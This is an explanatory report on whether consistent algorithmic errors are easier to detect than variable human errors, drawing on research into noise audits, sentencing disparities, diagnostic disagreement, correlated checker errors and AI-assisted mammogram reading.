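# Are deterministic AI errors easier to catch than noisy human errors?

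## What is the claim, and what would it mean to catch an error?

People and computer programs now make many of the same kinds of decision, such as which job applicants to interview, which defendants to hold before trial and which patients to offer extra care. Both make mistakes, but several economists and legal scholars argue that the programs' mistakes are easier to find and correct. An investigator can run the same case through a program a thousand times, then change one detail and run it again. Human decisions vary with the person and the day, and people often cannot explain their own choices. Computer scientists call a program deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. The broad claim is therefore that deterministic errors are easier to catch than people's variable errors.

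### The claim and its conditions

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) that discrimination by algorithm "can be more readily discovered and more easily fixed." An algorithm here is a set of computational rules that turns facts about a person into a score or a ranking. Mullainathan drew the lesson from two studies he had co-written, one of employers who favoured résumés with white-sounding names and one of a hospital algorithm that understated how sick Black patients were. Algorithms are easier to fix, in his account, because engineers can update software, while training meant to change people's unconscious attitudes seems to have a modest effect at best.

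In a talk earlier that year, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), Mullainathan explained the "discovered" half. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hiring manager would have treated Brendan's résumé differently with the name Jamal on it. Asking the manager is no use, because the manager may lie or not know. But an algorithm, in Mullainathan's words, "is the rule," so the researcher can change the name and run the program again.

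*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) works out the argument at length, but only for screening decisions, in which someone picks from a pool of candidates based on a prediction. One program, the "trainer", uses past data to produce another, the "screener", which scores new applicants. Before the trainer can run, a person has to write down which outcome to predict, decide which facts about applicants to make available, and assemble the training data. A police chief can say that the force wants good officers, but whoever builds the algorithm must choose between, say, arrests and rapport with the community. If they choose arrests, the force will hire people who are likely to make arrests. Human recruiters make the same sort of choice, but they seldom write it down and may not be aware of it.

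This forced specificity gives an investigator something to examine. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can work out what a program will do by reading its code: "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it." But an investigator with access can run it on real applicants, altered ones or simulated populations. An outsider with the firm's data and chosen outcome can also repeat the training. If the outsider's screener predicts much better than the firm's, the firm either did careless work or hid something. They argue that these methods let an investigator divide any gap between two groups into the parts that come from the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. What remains reflects differences between the groups that existed before anyone made a decision. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), a shorter restatement by the same four researchers,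 makes specificity central to the case because it lets investigators probe a decision in ways that human decisions rarely allow.

All of this holds only under certain conditions. Firms must store every component of the algorithm, including its training data, and open it to examination and experiment. Mullainathan adds the need for a well-funded regulator with highly trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that the United States lacked the "proper regulation" on which the case depends. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein remained optimistic but repeated a related caution, that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its inputs, or the thing it predicts, already reflect discrimination.

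The original claim is much narrower than the broad version. It concerns discrimination in screening decisions made by algorithms that outsiders can inspect. It also depends more on records and access than on determinism. Determinism adds a clean experiment, because if an investigator changes one input and the output changes, the change in input caused it. A way of measuring error is useful for seeing how much this helps and where it stops helping.

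### Bias and noise

Statisticians split the error in a set of judgments into two parts. Bias is the average error. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. (Unfair treatment of a group is a different matter, and goes by the name of discrimination throughout.) The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called the equation that joins them "completely trivial" and yet extremely important:

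mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments. Each error is the bias plus a remainder, so its square is the sum of the squared bias, the squared remainder, and a cross term. Over all the judgments, the squared remainders average to the squared noise, and the cross terms average to zero because the remainders sum to zero. The mean squared error is therefore the squared bias plus the squared noise.

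In an invented example, a house sells for $500,000, and we treat that price as the reference answer, meaning an answer known to be right. A fixed formula values the house five times and gives $520,000 each time. Five appraisers give $470,000, $490,000, $500,000, $510,000 and $530,000. In thousands of dollars, the formula has a bias of 20 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 20², or 400. The appraisers' errors are −30, −10, 0, 10 and 30, which average zero, so they have no bias. The squares of those errors average 400, so the appraisers have a noise of 20 and a mean squared error of 400. By this measure, the formula and the appraisers are equally bad.

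Someone who doesn't know the sale price is more likely to notice the appraisers' errors than the formula's. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, compares the situation to looking at shooting targets from behind, where the bull's-eye is hidden. An observer can still see that one team's shots are scattered, but not whether a tight cluster is in the right place. Similarly, anyone who compares the appraisers' figures, which differ by up to $60,000, will suspect a problem, while the formula's five identical answers make it look competent.

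Comparing the targets from the front probably gives the best intuitive case for thinking that a machine's consistent errors are easier to catch than noisy human ones. When shots cluster tightly below and to the left of the bull's-eye, an observer can predict where the next one will land, and the pattern suggests a cause, perhaps a bent gunsight. A wide scatter doesn't let the observer predict the next shot and suggests no cause beyond poor shooting.

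The picture assumes that every shot is aimed at the same target, but a valuation formula faces a different house each time. Suppose the formula values one house $20,000 too high and the house next door $20,000 too low on every run. The bias averaged over the two houses is zero, and there is no noise because neither figure varies, yet both figures are wrong. (The equation above still holds for each house separately.) Correcting for one error can also make another worse, even though both are the same on every run. If an owner knew only about the first error and subtracted $20,000 from every valuation, the first house's valuation would be right but the second's would be $40,000 too low.

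### Repeatable, patterned and shared errors

People tend to use the word "deterministic" for three properties of errors that don't always occur together. An error is repeatable if it recurs whenever the same system receives the same input. It is patterned if it affects a recognisable class of similar cases, so that one instance helps predict others. It is shared if several deciders, copies or models make it on the same case.

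Of these properties, determinism guarantees only repeatability. If the formula overvalues the first house because it counts a converted attic as a full storey, it will overvalue other houses with converted attics, so the error is also patterned. Errors scattered over houses with nothing visible in common are only repeatable. A rival firm's formula may value the same houses correctly, in which case the errors are not shared.

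Real machines have behaved like this. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong results when it divided certain pairs of numbers, because a lookup table in the chip was missing some entries. By one estimate, about one in nine billion random divisions failed. A user who saw only the numbers could hardly have guessed which divisions would fail, but an engineer who knew about the missing entries could work it out. So whether an error counts as patterned depends partly on how much the observer already knows.

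Human mistakes often have the opposite combination. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that they cluster. Somebody who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will do worse when tired or distracted. Yet the same person may solve the same problem the next morning. Schneier and Sanders thought that the language models of the time lacked this clustering and made errors at seemingly random points across all topics. Their essay was about the systems of early 2025 and included no measurements to support this observation, so it illustrates a possibility better than it describes current models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from a similar picture, in which the flaws of generative AI are "local" and "opaque". Areas of high error sit among areas of competence, and a small change in phrasing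 or formatting can flip the result.

A single accuracy score doesn't show these differences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a hundred tasks on average. The first fails the same thirty tasks on every run, while the second has a 30% chance of failing any task on any run. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by taking the success rate *p* on each task, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. The first agent scores the maximum of 1, because a task that always fails counts as just as consistent as one that always succeeds. The second scores 0.4², or 0.16. But the first agent's score doesn't show which thirty tasks it fails, or whether they have anything in common. Rabanser and colleagues measure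 predictability separately, by checking whether an agent's reported confidence matches its actual success. Even that is a little different from checking whether a human reviewer could recognise a pattern in the failures.

People do tend to assume a pattern, whether or not there is one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then let them revise their estimate after seeing how it had answered another. They used 18,972 such examples to model how people generalise, and compared these predictions with the actual performance of eight language models. When wrong answers were heavily penalised, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored worst. The margin was small (0.379 against 0.392 for the best, where higher is better) and these systems are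 now outdated, but the study still illustrates how a correct answer can mislead people. Llama-2 correctly tracked the players in a puzzle about a football match, and people took this as evidence that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it then failed.

Errors can also be shared without being repeatable or patterned. Five appraisers who read the same false newspaper story about a planned motorway might all undervalue a house, then value it properly a week later, after the paper has printed a correction. Software errors are more often both repeatable and shared, because every copy of a program behaves alike. This leads to the opposing worry that when many organisations rely on one program, its mistake reaches all of them at once, and no second decider gives a different answer that might reveal the error. The hospital algorithm that Mullainathan helped to examine had affected roughly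 100 million people.

### The four steps of catching an error

Catching an error means noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, correcting it, and confirming that the correction works. The claim that machines' errors are easier to catch may hold for only some of these steps, and the example of the invented house gives an idea of which ones.

Repeatability helps least with noticing an error. An owner who runs the formula again will get the same $520,000, while one who hires a second appraiser may well get a different figure and start asking questions. The formula's error can be noticed only by comparing its result with a reference answer, such as the sale price. The researchers who studied the hospital algorithm were able to compare its risk scores with records of the patients' health.

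A fixed formula helps most with finding the cause of an error. Suppose the converted attic adds $20,000 to the valuation. An investigator can discover this by running the formula twice, once with the attic in the file and once without, and seeing that the results differ by exactly $20,000. Now suppose the attic has the same effect on human appraisers, whose valuations also vary randomly with a standard deviation of $20,000. The difference between one appraisal with the attic and one without has a standard deviation of about $28,000, which is larger than the effect. The investigator would need eight independent appraisals of each version, sixteen in all, just for the effect to be twice its standard error. However, the two-run test requires access to the formula and a good guess about which detail to change. If the error has no visible pattern, the investigator may not know which detail to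 test.

Software errors that follow a pattern can be quick to correct. If an engineer changes how the formula counts attics, every later valuation changes too, whereas someone would have to persuade the appraisers one at a time. If the errors follow no pattern, the engineer can fix only the cases someone has already found.

To confirm a fix, the engineer can rerun the old cases and see immediately which figures have changed. It is much harder to confirm that people have changed. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a firm trained its hiring managers to ignore irrelevant details on a résumé, it would be very difficult to tell whether the training had worked, because human decisions are opaque. But reruns test only the cases in the file, and a change that corrects the valuation of attics may make the valuation of bungalows worse. For prediction algorithms, the usual safeguard is a "hold-out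 set", a batch of cases not used in training. Even then, Kleinberg and colleagues admit, outsiders often have to trust that the builder did not look at those cases first.

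## How noisy are human decisions, and why does the noise go unnoticed?

Customers of financial firms seldom seek a second assessment of the same case. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a longtime customer of a global firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices had the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. A noise audit deliberately collects separate judgments of the same case in this way.

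### How a noise audit works

Kahneman and colleagues ran audits at two financial firms. Managers wrote several realistic case files. About 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other each spent half a day putting dollar figures on two to four cases, as they would in their normal work. Everyone took part on the same day so that word of the exercise couldn't spread. The researchers didn't mention that they were studying reliability, in case people compared notes. The audits measured only disagreement, so nobody needed to know the right figures.

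The score is called a noise index. For any two employees, it is the difference between their figures divided by the average of the two. In *Noise*, a chapter of an online textbook, Collins gives the example of one person who recommends a price of $200 and another who recommends $400. The difference is $200 and the average is $300, so the index is about 67%. The auditor repeats the calculation for every pair of employees and averages the results. By this measure, the five appraisers whose valuations of the invented house ran from $470,000 to $530,000 have an index of just under 6%.

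Before the audits, executives at the two firms guessed that their staff would differ by 5% to 10%, which they considered acceptable. The actual averages were 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second, and no case at either firm scored below 34%. Among staff with at least five years in the job, the averages were about the same, at 46% and 62%.

An audit at an insurance company had a similar result. Kahneman told Nesterak that the company's executives expected the prices its underwriters set to vary by about 10%, and that the audit found about 55%. With a 55% difference, if one underwriter prices a policy at $10,000, another prices it at about $17,600. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, had a median difference of 43%. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert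 judgments vary, the median answer was 10%, about what the insurance executives had expected.

These firms are anonymous, so their figures are hard to check. But researchers have run the same kind of experiment on judges and published detailed results.

### Judges and doctors

Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, sent files on the same convicted defendants to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Twenty of the files came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and were representative of the courts' usual cases. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave fifteen years or more and another twelve gave eight years or less, so the wide range wasn't due to just one or two outliers.

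In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. They still disagreed in 12 cases even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each. Parole would have narrowed some of the gaps. In the extortion case, for instance, defendants would have become eligible after anywhere from one year to six years and eight months. But parole would not have narrowed the gap between prison and probation.

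Doctors disagree too. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book on noise cites a study in which two psychiatrists independently diagnosed 426 patients in state hospitals and agreed on the illness only half the time. Doctors also contradict themselves. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues cite, pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the two ratings differed only by chance, roughly 39% of the variance in a pathologist's ratings had nothing to do with the biopsy. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

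### Three kinds of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish disagreement between people, as among the psychiatrists, from one person's inconsistency over time, as with the pathologists. They also identify a third kind of noise. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, illustrates all three with judges who rule on claims for government benefits.

Level noise is variation between deciders' averages. One judge is strict with everybody and another is lenient. Pattern noise comes from deciders' different reactions to particular cases. One judge may be reluctant to award benefits for depression but not for chronic pain, while a second judge has the opposite tendency, and the two may still approve exactly the same share of claims. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who may be stricter when tired and more generous when happy. (The book treats occasion noise as a part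 of pattern noise and calls the rest "stable". Here pattern noise means only the stable part.) The three kinds add up in the same way as bias and noise:

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Suppose two judges sentence the same two offenders, and each judge would give a particular offender the same sentence on any day, so there is no occasion noise. Their sentences, in years, are as follows.

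| | Fraud | Robbery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge B | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Judge A's average sentence is one year below the overall average and Judge B's is one year above it, so the level noise is 1. If the judges differed only in level, A would give three years for the fraud and seven for the robbery. A actually gives one year less for the fraud and one year more for the robbery, and B does the reverse, so the pattern noise is also 1. The squares of these two noises add up to 2, which should equal the square of the total noise. It does, because both fraud sentences are two years from their average, a squared difference of 4, and both robbery sentences equal their average, a squared difference of 0, so the mean squared difference is 2.

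Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) made this kind of calculation with federal judges in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. They interviewed 264 judges and asked them to sentence 16 imaginary offenders, each described by seven facts such as age, criminal record and whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud. For the 208 judges in the main analysis, the facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variance in prison time. Differences between the judges' average sentences (level noise) accounted for 21%. Another 23% came from judges reacting differently to the same fact (pattern noise), and about half of that concerned how seriously they took fraud compared with robbery. The remaining 11% or so combines other effects, including any occasion noise, which can't be separated out because the judges saw each case only once.

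Partridge and Eldridge had also noticed that almost all of their 50 judges were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others. Very few were consistently severe or lenient, so "hanging judges" were not the main problem.

Pattern noise is hard to see in court records. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares the median sentences of 873 judges with those of colleagues in the same courthouse, using 301,326 defendants sentenced from 2016 to 2020. This comparison can identify a judge who is unusually strict overall, but it would not detect disagreement between two judges with the same median, even if they would sentence every defendant differently.

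The division also changes the comparison between people and machines. Kahneman told Nesterak that the book is mainly about differences between individuals, and it attributes more noise to stable patterns than to mood or the weather. If so, human decisions depend more on the person than on the day. A judge who always goes easy on fraud is fairly predictable to anyone who studies the judge's record, and if the leniency is a mistake, the error follows a pattern. People's decisions look scattered largely because an organisation employs many people, each with their own pattern.

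### Why nobody notices

Kahneman and colleagues report that neither of the financial firms had ever thought of reliability as an issue, even though noise on this scale should have been obvious if the audits are right.

Kahneman's explanation is that noise is a property of a set of judgments, so nobody can point to a single decision and say that noise caused its error. People can recognise bias in a single decision, such as when an employer turns down a good candidate because she is a woman, and the bias explains the error. The book calls this the "explanatory charisma" of bias. In one of the book's examples, as The Conversation reports it, an analyst declares a fingerprint a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. If the analyst had only the print to go on both times, the change is noise. If somebody mentioned in between that the ballistics evidence pointed elsewhere, the change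 is bias, and the remark explains it.

Kahneman probably makes bias sound too easy to spot. A rejected candidate may have lost to a stronger one, and a single decision rarely proves whether bias was the reason. But someone who suspects bias at least has a reason to investigate, whereas a defendant sentenced to fifteen years has no reason to suspect that another judge in the same courthouse would have given five.

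Noise also goes unnoticed because a bank or court normally gives each case to one person, which leaves no second judgment to compare. Giving it to two people would double the cost. Vasant Dhar, a professor of business and data science who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, points out that in most organisations nobody checks judgments against a true value or has a second expert look at them. The Eastern District of New York was a partial exception in the 1970s, when judges had to give two colleagues a chance to comment before passing sentence. All ten of the district's judges in Partridge and Eldridge's experiment had at least two years' experience of this, but they still disagreed widely when they sentenced alone.

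Without a second opinion, people assume that their colleagues would agree with them. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to confidence in one's own judgment and respect for other people's intelligence. Drivers and chess masters are often right to expect agreement, because years of quick, clear feedback have taught them all to see the same things. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and almost never finds out what happened to rejected applicants.

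People may not want to remove noise even after they discover it. Congress created sentencing guidelines for federal judges in 1984, but the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 2005. According to Kahneman, noise then returned to roughly its level before the guidelines, and the judges were happier.

### The argument for algorithms

If people can't or won't be consistent, an obvious alternative is to use algorithms. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein argues that public agencies make errors through both bias and noise, and that algorithms eliminate the noise. This prevents some unequal treatment, because two people with identical claims get the same answer. Algorithms may also reduce bias, since they rely on statistical predictors rather than mental shortcuts. In the interview on governance, Sunstein added that algorithms "might make big mistakes", but without unwanted variation. Arnold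 Kling, who reviewed the book for Econlib, thought the use of algorithms was its strongest implication, since reducing noise "amounts to asking humans to behave more like machines."

There is a good deal of evidence that consistency improves accuracy. Kahneman and colleagues count several hundred contests between experts and algorithms over 60 years, on tasks such as predicting how long cancer patients would live. The algorithms won about half and roughly tied the rest. Even a very crude rule can do well. For example, one can predict whether a borrower will default by choosing six to eight relevant facts, such as assets and liabilities, and giving them equal weight. Kahneman and colleagues report that in many settings such a rule is about as accurate as a statistical model fitted to real outcomes. It is also easy to build without outcome data, but then nobody has checked it against a reference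 answer. A bank that replaced its loan officers with this rule would remove their disagreements but might not know how large the remaining errors were.

Sunstein's best example of reduced bias is an algorithm that Kleinberg and other researchers built to predict which defendants judges could safely release before trial. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Sunstein explains that judges do worst with the riskiest defendants. Even the strictest judges don't limit their strictness to that group. If they did, they could reduce crime by the same amount while jailing only 48.2% as many people. Sunstein attributes the problem to "Current Offense Bias", a tendency to give too much weight to the current charge. Judges are therefore too harsh with some low-risk people who face serious charges and too lenient with some high-risk people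 who face minor ones. These mistakes may cancel out on average, so in this report's terms the tendency is better described as a patterned error than as a bias.

That example supports Sunstein's claim that algorithms can outperform judges, but it also shows that researchers can find a pattern in human errors without help from the people who make them. The researchers needed records of many decisions and a good prediction to compare them with.

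Some critics doubt that modern algorithms are noiseless. A reviewer for the *Michigan Law Review*, in *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the book lumps machine learning together with traditional programming. A traditional programmer writes the rules and can largely predict the results, whereas in machine learning the computer derives its own rules from examples. The distinction matters, but it doesn't refute Sunstein's point about bail, because developers can freeze a model that scores defendants after training, which makes it deterministic. Chatbots that choose their words partly at random can still give different answers to the same question.

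### How much of the variation is error?

A more basic objection is that variation isn't always a mistake. Kahneman accepts this, so he defines noise as "unwanted" variation. Nobody wants all film critics to agree, but an insurer wants its underwriters to. The Michigan reviewer replies that this definition leaves open the hard question of who decides what is unwanted. If some judges are lenient and others are average, why should the lenient judges count as noisy?

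When biopsy readings or insurance quotes differ, it is fairly clear that someone has made an error. As Collins puts it, "Two inconsistent decisions cannot both be right." This is less clear for prison sentences. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they hoped to achieve with each sentence, and a majority named the same goal in only 3 of the 16 cases. In half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave significantly longer terms, while those who hoped for rehabilitation tended to give shorter ones. In a subsample of 116 judges, attitudes to punishment, political views and region together explained about 40% of the differences in average prison time. An audit of sentencing therefore measures, in large part, disagreement about what punishment is for. Such disagreement can still do harm. Partridge and Eldridge started from the principle that a sentence shouldn't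 depend on which judge the defendant happens to get, and one can accept that principle while thinking each judge's philosophy reasonable. But because judges can reasonably disagree about the purpose of punishment, the amount of noise in their sentences doesn't measure the amount of error.

Variation can also reflect knowledge. Dhar notes that some people would call pattern noise an ability to tailor judgment to the case, but thinks it still makes the outcome less certain for the person concerned. This objection is stronger against studies of real decisions, where a judge may have noticed something that isn't in the record, than against audits, where everyone gets the same file. But an audit file may leave out facts that would have led the judges to agree. Clancy and colleagues concede that their seven facts are fewer than a real judge would have, but cite earlier research in which sentencing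 and parole decisions depended on only about five factors.

Partridge and Eldridge also considered that their judges never met the defendants and knew that nobody would serve the sentences. They saw little reason to think that meeting a defendant would make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher. They worried more that carelessness had inflated the disagreement, but reasoned that this should matter less for experienced judges handling familiar crimes. When they looked only at eight cases involving familiar crimes and the 32 judges with more than five years on the bench, the spread of sentences was almost the same. They also pointed out that different probation officers write up similar cases differently, a source of variation their experiment had excluded. On balance, they thought their figures were a reasonable approximation of what happened in court.

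When there is a reference answer, researchers can test whether reducing variation makes people more accurate. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *(De)Noise* that differences between people sometimes reflect valuable knowledge and values. In their experiment, 643 people estimated the prices of New York apartments and later reviewed their estimates. Some also received a computer's advice, while others reconsidered pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people. In both groups, the final estimates were more accurate and varied less from person to person than those of people who only reviewed their estimates one by one, so at least part of the original variation was error. However, the participants were not professional appraisers, and their differences probably reflected less private knowledge than appraisers' differences would.

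Noise can also conceal discrimination. The Michigan reviewer observes that if only some judges are especially harsh towards defendants of colour, their discrimination will show up as stable pattern noise. An audit might record the disagreement between judges without revealing its cause, unless someone compared how each judge treated defendants of different races.

A famous and heavily disputed finding about occasion noise comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 of the boards' rulings. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Many readers concluded that hunger makes judges harsher, and Kahneman and colleagues listed "the time since their last meal" among the irrelevant influences on judgment.

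Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases did not come up in random order. The boards tried to finish with one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 the psychologist Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly short, unfavourable ones at the end of a session. His simulations suggested the original study had overestimated the effect of breaks.

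Hunger may therefore have had little to do with it. The noise audits don't depend on this result. They compare judgments of identical files, so the order of real cases can't distort them. But most audits show each person a file only once, so they can't measure how much a person's judgment varies from day to day. Better evidence of that variation comes from experiments like the one with the pathologists, in which the same person judges the same case twice.

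## Which errors does checking twice reveal?

The pathologists who rated the same biopsies twice often gave different ratings, which showed that their judgments were unreliable. A fixed formula would have given each biopsy the same rating both times, whether or not it was correct. Repeating the work and comparing the results is the simplest way to look for mistakes, but it works much better on people than on deterministic machines. This is the most serious theoretical problem for the claim that deterministic errors are easier to catch.

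### The view from behind

In the shooting comparison that Kahneman and colleagues use, an observer looking at the back of the target can't tell a team that always hits the bull's-eye from one that is consistently off target. The observer can still measure how scattered the shots are as well as from the front.

Collins makes the same point with a bathroom scale. If the owner steps on it several times in a row and sees a different weight each time, they know something is wrong. But if it always shows four kilograms too much, an owner who doesn't know their true weight has no reason to doubt it.

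Kahneman told Nesterak, "If the judgements are variable, then the errors are variable." But judgments that never vary can still be wrong. A program that quoted every insurance customer a premium of one dollar would have a noise index of zero, the best possible score.

### What changes between two checks

Chemists distinguish random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which stay the same. *Treatment of random and systematic effects*, a page from a University of Tartu course on chemical analysis, illustrates both with a pipette, a tube for measuring out a fixed volume of liquid. Suppose the mark for 10.00 ml is actually at 10.01 ml. A chemist who fills the pipette many times will get slightly different volumes that average about 10.01 ml. Repeating the measurement more times will make that average more precise, but it will never show that the average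 is too high.

An error can also change from one type to the other, as the University of Tartu's *Random and systematic effects revisited* (2024) explains. The misplaced mark causes a systematic error for as long as the chemist uses the same pipette. If the laboratory uses different pipettes on different days, some marks will be a little high and others a little low, so the error becomes random and the results vary. Similarly, if many laboratories each own one pipette, each has a systematic error that it can't see, but the errors appear as scatter when the laboratories all measure the same sample and compare results. A laboratory that remakes its calibration solution every month may repeat the same error for weeks, but over half a year the error will vary from batch to batch and so become random.

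Repeating a measurement reveals only errors whose source changes between attempts. Rerunning a deterministic program on the same input changes nothing, so any error recurs. Much more changes when a second judge sentences the same offender, because much of the noise among judges comes from stable differences between them. Replacing fifty judges with one program would remove the disagreement that could have revealed errors, even if the program's errors were no larger than a typical judge's.

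To find a systematic error, a laboratory has to compare the pipette with a reference. In the University of Tartu example, the manufacturer guaranteed the volume to within 0.03 ml, and calibration showed that it was 10.006 ml. Using the measured volume cut this source's standard uncertainty from 0.017 ml to 0.0018 ml, and the laboratory could apply the same correction to all its later measurements. This is the advantage Mullainathan sees in algorithms. But according to the course, measuring a systematic error accurately can take a lot of work, and with reasonable effort a laboratory often can't tell whether there is one.

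### How much is a second opinion worth?

Suppose two checkers answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong with probability *e*. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability *e*². If their errors have a correlation of *r*, this rises to

*e*² + *re*(1 − *e*)

because the correlation is the excess over *e*², divided by the variance of a single checker's errors, *e*(1 − *e*). Dividing the whole expression by *e* gives the probability that the second checker is wrong when the first one is, which is *e* + *r*(1 − *e*). On a yes-or-no question, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Disagreement therefore flags the remaining share of the first checker's errors:

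1 − *e* − *r*(1 − *e*) = (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)

If each checker is wrong 10% of the time, a thousand cases divide up as follows.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Only the first wrong | Only the second wrong | Share of the first checker's errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.68 | 71 | 29 | 29 | 29% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The bottom row describes a deterministic program that checks its own work by running again. The second run repeats all hundred of the first run's errors. The top row describes someone whose mistakes are purely random, such as a clerk who occasionally ticks the wrong box. If the clerk goes through the same forms again the next day, the two sets of answers will differ on 90% of the first day's mistakes. Most pairs of checkers, including two AI models from different companies, fall in between.

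The table also shows that the first checker is wrong in only half of the disagreements, and the second checker is wrong in the other half. With independent errors, someone would have to review 180 disputed cases to correct 90 of the first checker's mistakes, and would need some way to tell who was right.

Errors can correlate even if the checkers never communicate, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each of two checkers has an independent 50% chance of error on the hardest fifth of cases and never errs on the rest. Each is still wrong 10% of the time overall. But whenever the first is wrong, the case must be a hard one, so the second has only a 50% chance of getting it right. Disagreement therefore flags half of the first checker's errors, instead of the 90% it would flag if all cases were equally hard. The correlation between the two checkers' errors is about 0.44.

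### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast cancer screening is a good test of this reasoning. In England, two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall. A second reader who can see the first one's decision may be swayed by it, which makes the two opinions less independent.

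Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, excluded cases in which the second reader had seen the first one's decision. This left 401,682 women with mammograms from 2012 to 2014. The readers agreed on 93.6% of women at their first screening and 97.2% of women who had attended before. High agreement is to be expected, because most women don't have cancer and most of their mammograms are easy to read.

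Quinn and colleagues compared the readers' decisions with what happened later. They counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at that screening, before the next one or at the next one. By this standard, 6,856 women had cancer, and the first reader had not recommended a recall for 3,343 of them. The second reader recommended a recall for only 418 of those 3,343 women, or about 13%. If the two readers' misses had been independent, the second would have flagged more than half. Neither reader recommended further tests for the other 2,925 women.

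Disagreement between the readers revealed a much larger share of false alarms than of misses. The first reader wanted to recall 17,050 women who turned out not to have cancer, and the second reader disagreed about 45% of them. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the two readers' misses and about 0.56 between their false alarms. This is probably because a tumour too faint for one reader is usually too faint for the other, while a harmless shadow looks suspicious to some readers and not others. Quinn and colleagues found the lowest agreement when both readers had high recall rates, apparently because such readers unnecessarily recall different women.

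The 13% probably understates the value of a second reader, since some of the cancers found at the next screening may not have been visible, or even present, three years earlier. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, did not count cancers found at the next screening. They followed 99,013 Dutch screenings for about two years, until the next one was due. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. Staff who took the X-rays prompted the discovery of six more, and 162 were diagnosed between screenings. The second reader therefore caught about a third of the 250 cancers that the first missed. The Dutch programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed, so the second reader also caused 530 extra false alarms.

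Arbitration can remove many of these false alarms. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined records of 805,206 women in England. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, but arbitration reduced this to 4.08%. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected, or 8.9%. Two readers with arbitration therefore found more cancers than one reader would have, with fewer recalls. However, the extra cancers tended to be smaller and less aggressive, so finding them early may have mattered less.

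### Replacing one reader with AI

An AI system that reads the same mammogram twice may well give the same answer twice, so it would make a poor second reader for itself. It can still be a good second reader for a person if the two make different mistakes.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five English screening services. They compared the two original readers with one original reader paired with the AI. The human and the AI together detected 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had detected. In this comparison, adding the AI as a second reader caught more cancers than adding a second person.

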